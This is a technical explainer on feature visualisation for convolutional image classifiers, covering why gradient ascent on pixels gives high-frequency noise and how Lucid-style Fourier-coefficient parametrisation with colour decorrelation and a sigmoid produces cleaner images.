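# Feature visualisation with frequency-parametrised images: method, findings and limits

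## Finding the input that excites a unit, and why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying artificial neural networks, mainly image classifiers. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and uses an optimiser, usually starting from random pixels, to produce an image to which that part responds as strongly as possible. A person then judges from the image what that part detects, such as an edge at some angle, a patch of fur or a dog's head. The method is also called activation maximisation, the name Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) gave it when they introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published what has become the standard version, in which the optimiser adjusts the waves that add up to an image instead of changing the pixels directly.

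The search for an input that excites a particular unit has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) open their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one stimulus after another, but with an artificial network a researcher can calculate how to improve the stimulus.

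### Units, activations and the gradient of an image

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, small blocks of learned weights, and applies every filter at many positions on the grid. At each position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation, and the element that computes it is a neuron. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and their activations map where the channel's pattern occurs in the image. The final layer gives one number per class, such as "bell pepper". Olah and his co-authors developed their method for a network of this kind, the 2014 classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

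A "unit" here is the neuron, channel, class output or direction in a layer's activation space that a researcher chooses to study. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the layer's neurons. We write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation when the input image is $x$.

Every operation in the chain is differentiable, apart from isolated kinks such as the one at zero. Training therefore can use the chain rule, working backwards from the output, to compute the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and applies the chain rule from the unit's activation back to the pixels. The resulting gradient, $\nabla a(x)$, gives the rate at which the activation would rise with each colour value of each pixel. It has the same shape as the image, so we can display it as a picture.

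The basic problem is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

and the simplest way to attack it is gradient ascent, which repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla a(x)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Erhan and colleagues added the condition $\|x\| = \rho$, which fixes the overall strength of the image. A unit in the first layer shows why some such condition is necessary. Before any non-linearity its activation is $w \cdot x + b$, so doubling the contrast of a good image makes it better without limit. With the norm fixed, the best image is $\rho\,w/\|w\|$, a scaled copy of the filter itself. For deeper units no such formula exists, and gradient ascent can promise only a local maximum, which may depend on the starting image.

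Erhan and colleagues' tests went better than that warning suggests. They trained two kinds of small network, deep belief nets and stacked denoising auto-encoders, on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. The optimiser started from random pixels and rescaled the image to the dataset's average norm after each step. Most of the nine random starts for a unit led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units gave pseudo-digits, and units trained on natural patches gave gratings and corners. When the researchers fed each finished pattern back into the network, it mainly excited the unit they had made it for. On 20 × 20 pixel patches, the search no longer converged on one pattern. They attributed this to the images' greater complexity and hoped that convolutional networks would do better. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman,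 2013) later visualised such networks and credited Erhan and colleagues with the idea of gradient ascent in image space.

### Why synthesise an image when photographs exist

An easier way to learn what excites a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples and commonly look at the top nine.

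Photographs include whatever else was in front of the camera, which can make it hard to tell what a unit is responding to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. They add that the most informative image may be missing from the collection, that the top nine images may show only one of several things the unit responds to, and that someone still has to work out what the images have in common. Erhan and colleagues raised much the same points in 2009, asking how many examples to keep and how to combine them.

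Olah and colleagues argue for synthesis because optimisation separates what causes the activation from what accompanies the cause. For example, branches appear in photographs of birds because birds sit on them, but a branch should appear in a synthesised image only if drawing one raises the activation. Synthesis also permits experiments that a fixed collection of images does not, such as finding how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well.

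They concede that dataset examples have a large advantage of their own, because a collection is varied and includes images that excite the unit weakly or moderately, whereas optimisation tends to produce a single extreme case. The causal argument is also limited to suggesting that what the optimiser drew raised the activation, and gives no reason to think that any of it ever occurs in a photograph. Plain gradient ascent on a large convolutional network can produce images that look very unlike photographs.

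### What plain gradient ascent produces

Plain gradient ascent raises the activation, but it fills the image with fine, garish patterns in which a person can recognise little or nothing. Nguyen and colleagues show an image produced this way for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, which the network classifies as a bell pepper although no person would. Olah and colleagues call such a result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". In their experiments, carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise. Long runs brought out some of what the neuron detects, but the fine patterns still dominated.

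Starting the same update from a photograph leads to adversarial examples, which are images that look almost unchanged to a person but that the network labels differently. In the best-known case, the network labels a slightly altered image of a school bus "ostrich". In both feature visualisation and adversarial examples, the optimiser finds small-scale changes that strongly affect the output but mean nothing to a person. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025) also links the high-frequency patterns in unregularised visualisations to a network's lack of robustness to adversarial examples.

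The unit does respond to the noisy image, so the search has found a good solution to the problem as stated. Getting a different kind of image means changing either the problem or which of its many good solutions the optimiser reaches.

### Frequency, magnitude and phase

"High-frequency" has an exact meaning here. Any image is a sum of striped waves, each with its own spacing and direction. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles it completes per pixel. Slow changes of brightness across a sky have low frequency and fine detail has high frequency. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds the waves. For a grey image of $N \times N$ pixels, with $x[m,n]$ the brightness in column $m$ and row $n$,

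$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}.$$

The coefficient $F(u,v)$ describes the wave that completes $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it. The wave's spatial frequency is $f = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}/N$, where $u$ and $v$ range from $-N/2$ to $N/2$. Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ is the strength of the wave and whose phase is an angle that fixes where the crests lie. The inverse transform adds the waves up and returns the original image exactly. The fast Fourier transform computes both transforms efficiently.

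In a 4 × 4 pixel image whose rows all read 3, 1, 1, 3, the coefficient for average brightness is $F(0,0) = 32$, and the only other non-zero coefficients are $F(1,0) = 8 + 8i$ and its mirror image $F(-1,0) = 8 - 8i$. $F(1,0)$ has a magnitude of about 11.3 and a phase of 45°. If the image is shifted one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the front, every row reads 3, 3, 1, 1 and $F(1,0)$ becomes $8 - 8i$. Its magnitude is still about 11.3 because the stripes are the same, but its phase is now −45° because they have moved. If the rows instead read 3, 1, 3, 1, the only non-zero coefficient besides $F(0,0)$ is $F(2,0) = 16$, at 0.5 cycles per pixel. No horizontal wave can be finer than that, because it already alternates at every pixel.

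In photographs of natural scenes, the power (squared magnitude) at spatial frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, although the exact slope varies from scene to scene. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. This concentration of power at low frequencies means that neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest horizontal wave has 112 times the frequency of the coarsest, so it has about one part in 12,500 of the power.

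The usual starting image is made of random pixels, which, unlike a photograph, have the same power on average at every frequency. Most of the directions in which the image can change are also high-frequency, since three quarters of a square image's Fourier coefficients have a horizontal or vertical frequency above 0.25 cycles per pixel. An optimiser that treats all pixels equally gives no preference to the lower frequencies.

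### Where the fine patterns come from

Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form. They suspect strided convolution and pooling, two common operations in convolutional networks that shrink the grid of activations in deeper layers.

A convolution with a stride of 2 applies its filter at every second position. In the backward pass, a transposed convolution spreads the gradient from the small grid to the large one. It inserts zeros between the values and then applies the filter, which can leave periodic artefacts (Shu, 2026, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*). *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) works through the arithmetic. If the filter is 3 pixels wide and the stride is 2, successive windows along one line cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, so every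 second pixel falls under two windows and its neighbours under one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, and some pixels receive contributions from four times as many windows as others. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that is unrelated to the content of the image. Learned weights could even it out, but Odena and colleagues found that training rarely achieves this in networks that generate images by the same operation. Several such layers in a row can produce artefacts at several scales.

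Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window and discards the rest, so the whole gradient for that window goes back to the position that held it and the other positions get zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the positions. Odena and colleagues blamed max pooling for the less regular part of the noise. Earlier evidence for this came from Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), who computed the shortest path between two images as measured in the internal representation of VGG, a well-known classifier, in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*. For simple geometric deformations, the intermediate images contained conspicuous aliasing, the false patterns that coarse sampling creates. VGG's convolutions do no subsampling, so Hénaff and Simoncelli attributed the aliasing to the network's 2 × 2 max pooling, which they replaced with L2 pooling, a smoother kind.

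The most direct test comes from *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), in which Muzellec, Fel and colleagues sought cleaner attribution maps, which mark the pixels responsible for a network's decision. They measured how much high-frequency power the gradient contains after each layer of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The power jumped at each max-pooling step. Untrained networks with random weights showed a similar jump, so training is not the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling lowered the power, as did reducing the pooling stride in VGG16 to 1. Raising the stride from 2 to 4 made no clear difference. Some high-frequency power remained in ResNet50 even with average pooling, and they thought it might come from striding elsewhere.

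This is good evidence about gradients, though it does not come from the long optimisation that feature visualisation needs. A small update along the gradient raises the activation by about $\eta\,\|\nabla a\|^2$, which is, up to a constant, the gradient's power summed over all frequencies. Plain ascent therefore copies the gradient's spectrum into the image, including its artefacts. Because the sampling grid stays fixed, the artefacts can build up in the same places at each step. Consistent with this, Odena and colleagues observed that the artefacts shrank when DeepDream, a program that excites a whole layer at once, applied the network at a different offset on each step. Random shifts of this kind later became a standard part of the method.

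This explanation has two limits. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small input changes almost as well, which suggests that the high frequencies hold little general information about the network. Yet images made of high frequencies do excite units, and uneven gradients alone do not explain why. Odena and colleagues thought the checkerboards might make adversarial examples worse, because a few pixels get an outsized influence on the output, but they had not investigated it. The explanation is also specific to one kind of network. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and have no max pooling, gained less from the filtering that Muzellec and colleagues proposed. *DAVE* (2026), a paper on attribution in transformers, reports that they have their own artefacts, grid-like patterns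 that come from the patches and from the routing of attention between them.

The networks of 2009 were fully connected, with no pooling or strides, so neither source of artefacts was present. This may explain their clean results, but small, simple images may have been enough on their own, and those experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Remedies before 2017, and their price

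Most early remedies changed the problem. They subtracted a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image becomes less natural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big).$$

Some penalties discouraged pixels of extreme intensity. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. That year Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image slightly at each optimisation step. Yosinski and colleagues combined several new regularisers in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) because earlier versions of the method had given less recognisable images.

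Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that blurring the image at every step corresponds to penalising the squared brightness gradient, summed over the image. One Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the Fourier coefficient at frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, a wave with a period of four pixels keeps 29 per cent of its strength after one step and about four millionths after ten. A wave with a period of a hundred pixels still has 98 per cent after ten steps.

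Suppressing high frequencies removes the noise but also softens the edges. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose crests line up at one place, and without the high frequencies it becomes a gradual ramp. Total variation softens edges less because it penalises a jump in brightness equally whether the jump happens across one pixel or ten, while the squared penalty is ten times larger for the one-pixel jump. But total variation still penalises every edge, and Olah and colleagues object to both methods because frequency penalties discourage legitimate fine structure along with the noise. In 2016 Tyka tried a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour and so preserves strong edges. This helped somewhat, but the filter has a contrast setting that must be chosen by hand.

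Even with these penalties, the images matched photographs only locally. A visualisation of the bell-pepper class might show scattered fragments of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. Stronger constraints, such as generative models trained on photographs, give more realistic images. But the more such a model shapes the image, the harder it is to tell which parts come from the unit, a difficulty that synthesis was supposed to avoid.

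Another line of work left the image alone and smoothed the gradient. Øygard did this in 2015, with the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, G_\sigma * \nabla a(x),$$

where $G_\sigma *$ stands for a Gaussian blur. The difference looks slight, but as Baust and colleagues point out, each contribution now passes through the blur only once. When the image itself gets the blur, the first contribution has been through it ten times after ten steps. The four-pixel wave in the example above therefore grows at 29 per cent of its former rate and never decays. If the gradient keeps pushing for an edge in one place, the edge will form, only more slowly.

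Neither smoothing the gradient nor smoothing the image works best in every case. For the "king crab" class of the classifier VGG19, Baust and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient alone gave images with only fine detail, while smoothing the image gave both coarse and fine structure. They also reconstructed photographs from a network's internal response and used a second network to classify the reconstructions. For VGG19, the second network classified 43.5 per cent correctly when they smoothed only the gradient, and 13.8 per cent when they smoothed both the gradient and the image. For DenseNet121, a later design, the corresponding figures were 4.5 and 10.4 per cent.

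In 2016 Mordvintsev went further than blurring. He split the gradient into bands of coarse and fine detail and normalised the strength of each band, so that the fine bands no longer dominated the coarse ones. This greatly improved the pictures of individual neurons. Olah then reinterpreted the method as gradient descent in a different set of coordinates, which led them both to optimise scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels.

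## Building an image from frequency coefficients

In Mordvintsev and Olah's method, the optimiser adjusts a table of numbers that describe waves. A fixed chain of operations turns the table into an image before each pass through the network. Every operation is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the numbers in the table, not just the pixels. The example throughout is a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels.

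*Feature Visualization* briefly describes the method as gradient descent in the Fourier basis, with the frequencies scaled to have equal energy and the colours decorrelated. The details are in the code, which Olah and his co-authors released as *Lucid*, a research library for the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Independent developers adapted it for the PyTorch framework as *Lucent*. Other programmers have copied the image-building routine into smaller programs, including *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) and a PyTorch module, *Source code for visual.images*. These two copies agree on every constant given below, but another port uses different ones.

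### Random coefficients

The process starts with random numbers. For each wave and each of three colour axes, the program draws two numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the default in Lucent. They are the real and imaginary parts of a complex coefficient:

$$z_k(u,v) = a_k(u,v) + i\,b_k(u,v), \qquad a_k,\, b_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01^2), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

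```
z = 0.01 * (randn(3, 128, 65) + 1j * randn(3, 128, 65))
```

The optimiser changes only the frequency coefficients. It can adjust both the real and imaginary parts of each one, so it can alter a wave's magnitude as well as its phase. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), a later version for larger networks, fixes the magnitudes.

The table has 65 columns instead of 128 because the brightness values of an image are real numbers. Reversing the signs of $u$ and $v$ in the Fourier transform only reverses the sign of the exponent, so for a real image $F(-u,-v)$ is the complex conjugate of $F(u,v)$, with the same magnitude and the opposite phase. The coefficients $8+8i$ and $8-8i$ in the earlier 4 × 4 example were such a pair. Either member of a pair determines the other, so the program keeps only the columns from $u = 0$ to $u = 64$.

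That makes 128 × 65 = 8,320 complex values per colour axis, or 49,920 real numbers for all three. This is 768 more than the 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values in the image. The surplus comes from the columns $u = 0$ and $u = 64$. The partner of $(0,v)$ is $(0,-v)$, which lies in the same column. The same happens at $u = 64$, because frequencies 64 and −64 describe the same wave on a grid of 128 pixels. Each of these columns therefore contains both members of its pairs and uses 256 real numbers when 128 would be enough, which adds up to 768 extra numbers over two columns and three colour axes.

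The random values in these two columns do not usually obey the symmetry. The standard inverse transform in effect averages each value with the conjugate of its partner, so the resulting image is still real. The surplus numbers add no new images, but they allow slightly different tables to produce the same one.

### The frequency scaling

The program next multiplies every coefficient by a fixed factor that depends on the wave's spatial frequency $f$:

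$$s(f) = \frac{1}{\max(f,\ 1/N)^{\,p}}, \qquad F_k(u,v) = \sqrt{wh}\; s(f)\; z_k(u,v).$$

```
F = sqrt(w * h) * s * z
```

Here $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height in pixels, $N$ is the larger of the two, and $p$ is the decay power, which is 1 by default. The lower bound of $1/N$ prevents division by zero at $f = 0$ and gives the average brightness the same factor as the coarsest wave.

The choice $p = 1$ follows from the statistics of photographs. If power falls as $1/f^2$, magnitude falls as $1/f$, and dividing a photograph's coefficients by $1/f$ leaves numbers of roughly equal size at all frequencies. This is the "equal energy" of the 2017 recipe. Multiplying a table of equally sized random numbers by $1/f$ produces a spectrum that slopes like a photograph's. A larger $p$ makes the slope steeper. In the 128-pixel image, the scaling factor for the coarsest wave is about 90 times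 that for the finest with $p = 1$, and 8,192 times with $p = 2$.

The factor $\sqrt{wh}$, here 128, makes the full Fourier transform unitary. The standard inverse transform divides by the number of pixels, $wh$ (NVIDIA, *Inverse FFT*), so multiplying by $\sqrt{wh}$ first leaves a division by $\sqrt{wh}$. Girod's *Eigenimages* (2013) describes a unitary transform as a rotation of the coordinate system that conserves the length of vectors. Apart from the effect of $s$, a change in the coefficients therefore produces a change of about the same size in the image, whatever the image's dimensions. The match is inexact because most stored coefficients represent two waves, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

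The port with different constants is a PyTorch program by elichen that shares the title *Feature Visualization* with the 2017 article. Its decay power is nominally 0.75, but the code applies it to the squared frequency, so the exponent on $f$ is 1.5. The port also scales frequency so that the factor is exactly 1 in the corner of the spectrum, and it applies the floor after raising to the power, whereas Lucid applies it before. The two versions compare as follows for the 128-pixel image, before any normalisation.

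| Wave | Spatial frequency | Factor with Lucid's formula | Factor in elichen's port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0 | 128 | 90.5 |
| One cycle across the image | 1/128 | 128 | 90.5 |
| Four cycles across the image | 4/128 | 32 | 90.5 |
| One cycle in ten pixels | 0.1 | 10 | 18.8 |
| Finest horizontal wave | 0.5 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Finest diagonal wave (the corner) | 0.707 | 1.41 | 1 |

The ratio between the largest and smallest factors is the same, but elichen's port gives all waves of up to four cycles the same factor, and its factors then fall more steeply. It also shrinks every coefficient slightly towards zero at each step, a penalty not described in the 2017 recipe. Pictures of the same unit from two ports can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the network.

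### From waves to a grid of values

The inverse fast Fourier transform for real images adds up the waves, supplying the missing half of the spectrum by symmetry:

$$c_k[m,n] = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} F_k(u,v)\; e^{\,2\pi i (um/w\, +\, vn/h)}.$$

```
c = irfft2(F) / 4
```

Neither of the two agreeing copies includes a reason for the division by 4. It weakens all waves equally, so it doesn't change the balance between coarse and fine ones. It also keeps the values small when they reach the sigmoid function near the end of the chain. The sigmoid is most sensitive to changes when its inputs are small.

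Suppose every coefficient is zero except $z_1(1,0) = 1$, which belongs to the wave that completes one cycle across the image. Scaling multiplies it by 128 × 128 = 16,384. The inverse transform divides by the number of pixels, also 16,384, and the wave's mirror partner doubles the result, giving a cosine of amplitude 2. Dividing by 4 reduces the amplitude to 0.5. If the single coefficient of 1 belongs to the wave with a period of four pixels instead, the factor $s$ is 4 rather than 128, and the amplitude is about 0.016. Equal coefficients therefore produce a coarse wave 32 times as strong as the fine one.

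### Colour

The three grids are not yet red, green and blue. In photographs those three values rise and fall together, since a brightly lit surface usually reflects more of all of them. The Fourier transform does nothing about this. It removes correlations between positions, provided that they are the same everywhere in the image, but a pixel's red value still goes with its green one. Olah and his co-authors therefore measured the colour correlations in the training images and let the optimiser work on three uncorrelated colour axes. A matrix then converts those axes to red, green and blue:

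$$M = \begin{pmatrix} q_1 & q_2 & q_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 \\ 0.27 \\ 0.27 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 \\ 0.00 \\ -0.09 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 \\ -0.05 \\ 0.03 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t[m,n] = \frac{M}{0.462}\; c[m,n].$$

```
t = (M / 0.462) @ c        # at every pixel
```

The rows of $M$ give red, green and blue, and the columns are the three colour axes. The first column, $q_1$, is nearly grey, so a higher value on this axis brightens the pixel and barely changes its hue. The second axis runs between red and blue, and the third between green and magenta (a mixture of red and blue). The columns differ in length, so the same change in $c$ moves the colour 3.6 times as far along the grey axis as along the red-blue axis, and 7.5 times as far as along the green-magenta axis. This is the colour counterpart of the frequency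 scaling, because brightness varies much more than hue in photographs.

Lucid calls this option "decorrelate". The name refers to the values the optimiser adjusts, which are uncorrelated until the matrix puts the correlations back.

The article and the code differ. The article mentions a Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular matrix, but $M$ is not triangular. Its only zero is the central entry, which is due to rounding, and its name in the code refers to the square root of a singular value decomposition (SVD). Alexander Chebykin raised the question in the Stack Overflow thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (2020), and a user called ProGamerGov supplied the recipe.

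Both factorisations do the job. If the three values in $c$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix of $Mc$ is $MM^{\mathsf T}$. All that $M$ has to satisfy is

$$MM^{\mathsf T} = C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of red, green and blue in the dataset. The Cholesky factor is the lower-triangular solution. The SVD writes $C = USU^{\mathsf T}$, with perpendicular axes in the columns of $U$ and the variances along them in the diagonal matrix $S$, so $U\sqrt{S}$ is another solution. Any two solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the colour axes, and rotating uncorrelated values of equal variance leaves them uncorrelated.

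Multiplying Lucid's $M$ by its transpose gives correlations of 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. Chebykin reported that the matrix matched the covariance he had measured himself, apart from a constant factor. The Cholesky factor of the same covariance is roughly

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.11 & 0 \\ 0.23 & 0.13 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix},$$

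whose axes are a slightly reddish grey, a blue-green and a pure blue. Under plain gradient ascent it makes no difference which of the two matrices the program uses, because a small step changes $t$ by an amount proportional to $MM^{\mathsf T}$ times the gradient, and $MM^{\mathsf T}$ is the same for both. It can make a difference to Adam, the optimiser that Olah and his co-authors used, because Adam sets the step size separately for each coordinate.

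The number 0.462 is the length of the longest column. Nobody in the thread was certain why the code divides by it, but the division scales all three axes equally, so it does not affect the decorrelation.

Handling space and colour one after the other is a simplification, because the same colour matrix is applied to every wave, coarse or fine. If colours correlate differently in broad areas than in fine texture, some correlation will remain. In *Spatio-Chromatic Decorrelation by Shift-Invariant Filtering*, Brown, Süsstrunk and Fua derived filters that handle space and colour together.

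### The sigmoid and the network

The values in $t$ can still be any real number, while the colour values of an image must lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function squeezes them into that range:

$$x = \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

```
x = sigmoid(t)
```

A value of 0 becomes 0.5, or mid-grey, while large positive values approach 1 and large negative values approach 0 without reaching them. This serves the same purpose as the fixed norm used by Erhan and colleagues, because each further doubling of the contrast has less effect.

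The coarse wave from the example, with amplitude 0.5 on the grey axis, now varies in brightness between about 0.43 and 0.57. The four-pixel wave varies only between 0.498 and 0.502, too little to see.

Optimisation starts from a random image that is almost uniformly grey. When the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.01, the colour values of the 128-pixel image differ from mid-grey by about 0.003 on average, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In their tutorial, the developers of Lucent warn that the result is sometimes a grey image, especially without random transformations, and suggest starting with larger random values. They suspect that the optimiser finds no better image nearby. This could happen if the unit has zero activation everywhere on a grey image, because it would then pass back no gradient.

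Finally the image goes through the network, usually after a small random shift, rotation and change of scale, and the program reads off the activation of the chosen unit:

$$a = a(x).$$

```
a = network(transform(x))[unit]
```

### The way back

Gradient ascent on pixels needs only the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$. The Fourier version carries it further back, through the same operations in reverse order:

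$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial t} = x(1-x)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}, \qquad
\frac{\partial a}{\partial c} = \frac{M^{\mathsf T}}{0.462}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial t}, \qquad
\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = \kappa\,\frac{s(f)}{4\sqrt{wh}}\;\mathrm{FFT}\!\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial c}\right).$$

```
g_t = x * (1 - x) * g_x
g_c = (M / 0.462).T @ g_t
g_z = kappa * s / (4 * sqrt(w * h)) * rfft2(g_c)
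```

The real and imaginary parts of $\partial a/\partial z$ are the derivatives with respect to $a_k$ and $b_k$. The constant $\kappa$ is 2 for a coefficient that represents two waves, and 1 in the columns $u = 0$ and $u = 64$. TensorFlow and PyTorch compute these derivatives automatically from the forward pass.

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the derivative of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 at mid-grey but only about 0.01 at a value of 0.99, so pixels that are nearly black or white change slowly. The transposed matrix converts the red, green and blue gradients into gradients along the three colour axes.

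Changing a coefficient changes the whole image, so the derivative with respect to that coefficient has to combine the gradients at all the pixels. The forward Fourier transform does this by measuring how closely the pixel gradient resembles each wave. It concentrates a checkerboard artefact, which is spread over thousands of pixels in the gradient, into a few high-frequency coefficients, and the small values of $s$ at those frequencies then weaken it. The scaling weakens it again when the program builds the next image from the updated coefficients.

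The optimiser takes a step and the cycle repeats. Olah and his co-authors ran it for 2,560 steps with a learning rate (Adam's basic step size) of 0.05. The port by ryanholbrook uses the same learning rate but 500 steps by default, while elichen's uses a learning rate of 0.004, so step counts are not comparable across programs either.

### A change of coordinates that excludes no image

A scaling that favours low frequencies so heavily looks like a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. It is not one, because each step from the coefficients to the image can be undone. Take any image whose colour values lie strictly between 0 and 1. The inverse of the sigmoid, $t = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, recovers $t$. The matrix $M$ has an inverse, since its determinant is not zero, and this recovers $c$. The Fourier transform of $c$ gives the scaled spectrum, and dividing by $s(f)$ gives the coefficients:

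$$z_k = \frac{4}{\sqrt{wh}\; s(f)}\;\mathrm{FFT}(c_k), \qquad c = 0.462\; M^{-1}\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

```
z = 4 * rfft2(0.462 * inv(M) @ log(x / (1 - x))) / (sqrt(w * h) * s)
```

The division is always possible because $s$ is never zero; its smallest value, in the corner of the spectrum, is 1.41. Pure black and pure white are the only colours that cannot be produced exactly, because they would need infinite values of $t$. However, a colour value of 0.001 needs only $t = -6.9$ and is black in an ordinary image file.

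The port by elichen includes functions that undo the colour and Fourier steps, so optimisation can start from a photograph. It does not undo the sigmoid, a shortcut that the frequency coordinates do not require, so the photograph comes back with altered contrast.

Any noisy image that gradient ascent on pixels can produce can therefore also be built from frequency coefficients. In the example, the four-pixel stripes need a coefficient of 32 to appear as strongly as the coarse wave does with a coefficient of 1. Repeated blurring, by contrast, would gradually remove the stripes. The Fourier version allows the same images as the pixel version, and each image produces the same activation, so if the Fourier version gives cleaner pictures, the cause must be the path the optimiser takes.

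### Pixels and small networks as alternatives

Lucid and Lucent can also optimise pixel values directly. The example image then has 49,152 parameters, each of which affects only one position, whereas a Fourier coefficient affects all of them. The Lucent tutorial compares pixels, Fourier coefficients, and Fourier coefficients with colour decorrelation for channel 476 of a layer in InceptionV1. Lucent's developers say that the pixel version tends to give grainy, high-frequency patterns and that the Fourier version looks better. They judged this by eye, but anyone can repeat the comparison with a few lines of code.

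A more radical alternative describes the image by a small neural network, called a compositional pattern producing network (CPPN). It takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there:

$$(m, n) \;\longrightarrow\; (\text{red}, \text{green}, \text{blue}).$$

```
x[m, n] = cppn(m, n)
```

The optimiser adjusts the weights of this small network while those of the network under study stay fixed. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) applies the idea to feature visualisation and reports distinctive images that resemble paintings made with light. Because the small network accepts any coordinates, it can render the same picture at any resolution. Broad shapes appear early in the optimisation and details later, since changing one weight affects large parts of the image.

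With Lucent's default of eight layers of 24 channels, a CPPN has 8,451 weights and biases, however large the image is. This is far fewer than the number of pixels, so the network cannot produce most images. Neighbouring points tend to get similar colours, and Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, found that CPPN images are too smooth and lack fine detail. They extended the network to describe each pixel's colour by several frequencies.

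*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that the quality of an image generated by a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) depends heavily on the network's depth and activation functions, with deeper networks giving finer detail. This makes it harder to understand a unit, because a smooth picture might mean that the unit responds to smooth shapes, or only that the CPPN could not produce anything else. Fourier coefficients avoid that ambiguity because they can describe any texture that pixels can.

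## Why changing the coordinates changes the picture

Pixels and Fourier coefficients describe the same images, but one step of the optimiser changes the waves in an image by different amounts depending on which of the two it adjusts. To calculate the difference, it is enough to use a simplified pipeline without the colour matrix, the sigmoid and a few constant factors. These hardly affect the balance between coarse and fine waves while the image is still close to mid-grey.

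### One step of plain gradient ascent

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the Fourier transform in its orthonormal form, which preserves lengths, and let $S$ be the diagonal matrix that multiplies each coefficient by its frequency scaling $s(f)$. The image is then

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1} S z.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $S\mathcal{F}\,\nabla a(x)$. A step of size $\eta$ along it changes $z$ by $\eta S\mathcal{F}\,\nabla a(x)$, and therefore changes the image by

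$$\Delta x = \eta\, \mathcal{F}^{-1} S^2 \mathcal{F}\, \nabla a(x).$$

Read from right to left, the formula splits the pixel gradient into waves, multiplies each wave by $s(f)^2$ and adds the waves up again. The factor $s(f)$ is squared because it applies twice, first when the pixel gradient is converted to a gradient on the coefficients and again when the updated coefficients are converted to the next image.

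In the 128-pixel image, $s$ is 128 for the coarsest wave ($f = 1/128$) and 2 for the finest horizontal one ($f = 0.5$). The squares are 16,384 and 4, so the same gradient changes the coarse wave 4,096 times as much as the fine one. If an artefact at the finest frequency is ten times as strong in the pixel gradient as the coarse wave, gradient ascent on pixels makes the artefact grow ten times as fast as the coarse wave. In the Fourier version, the coarse wave grows about 410 times as fast as the artefact.

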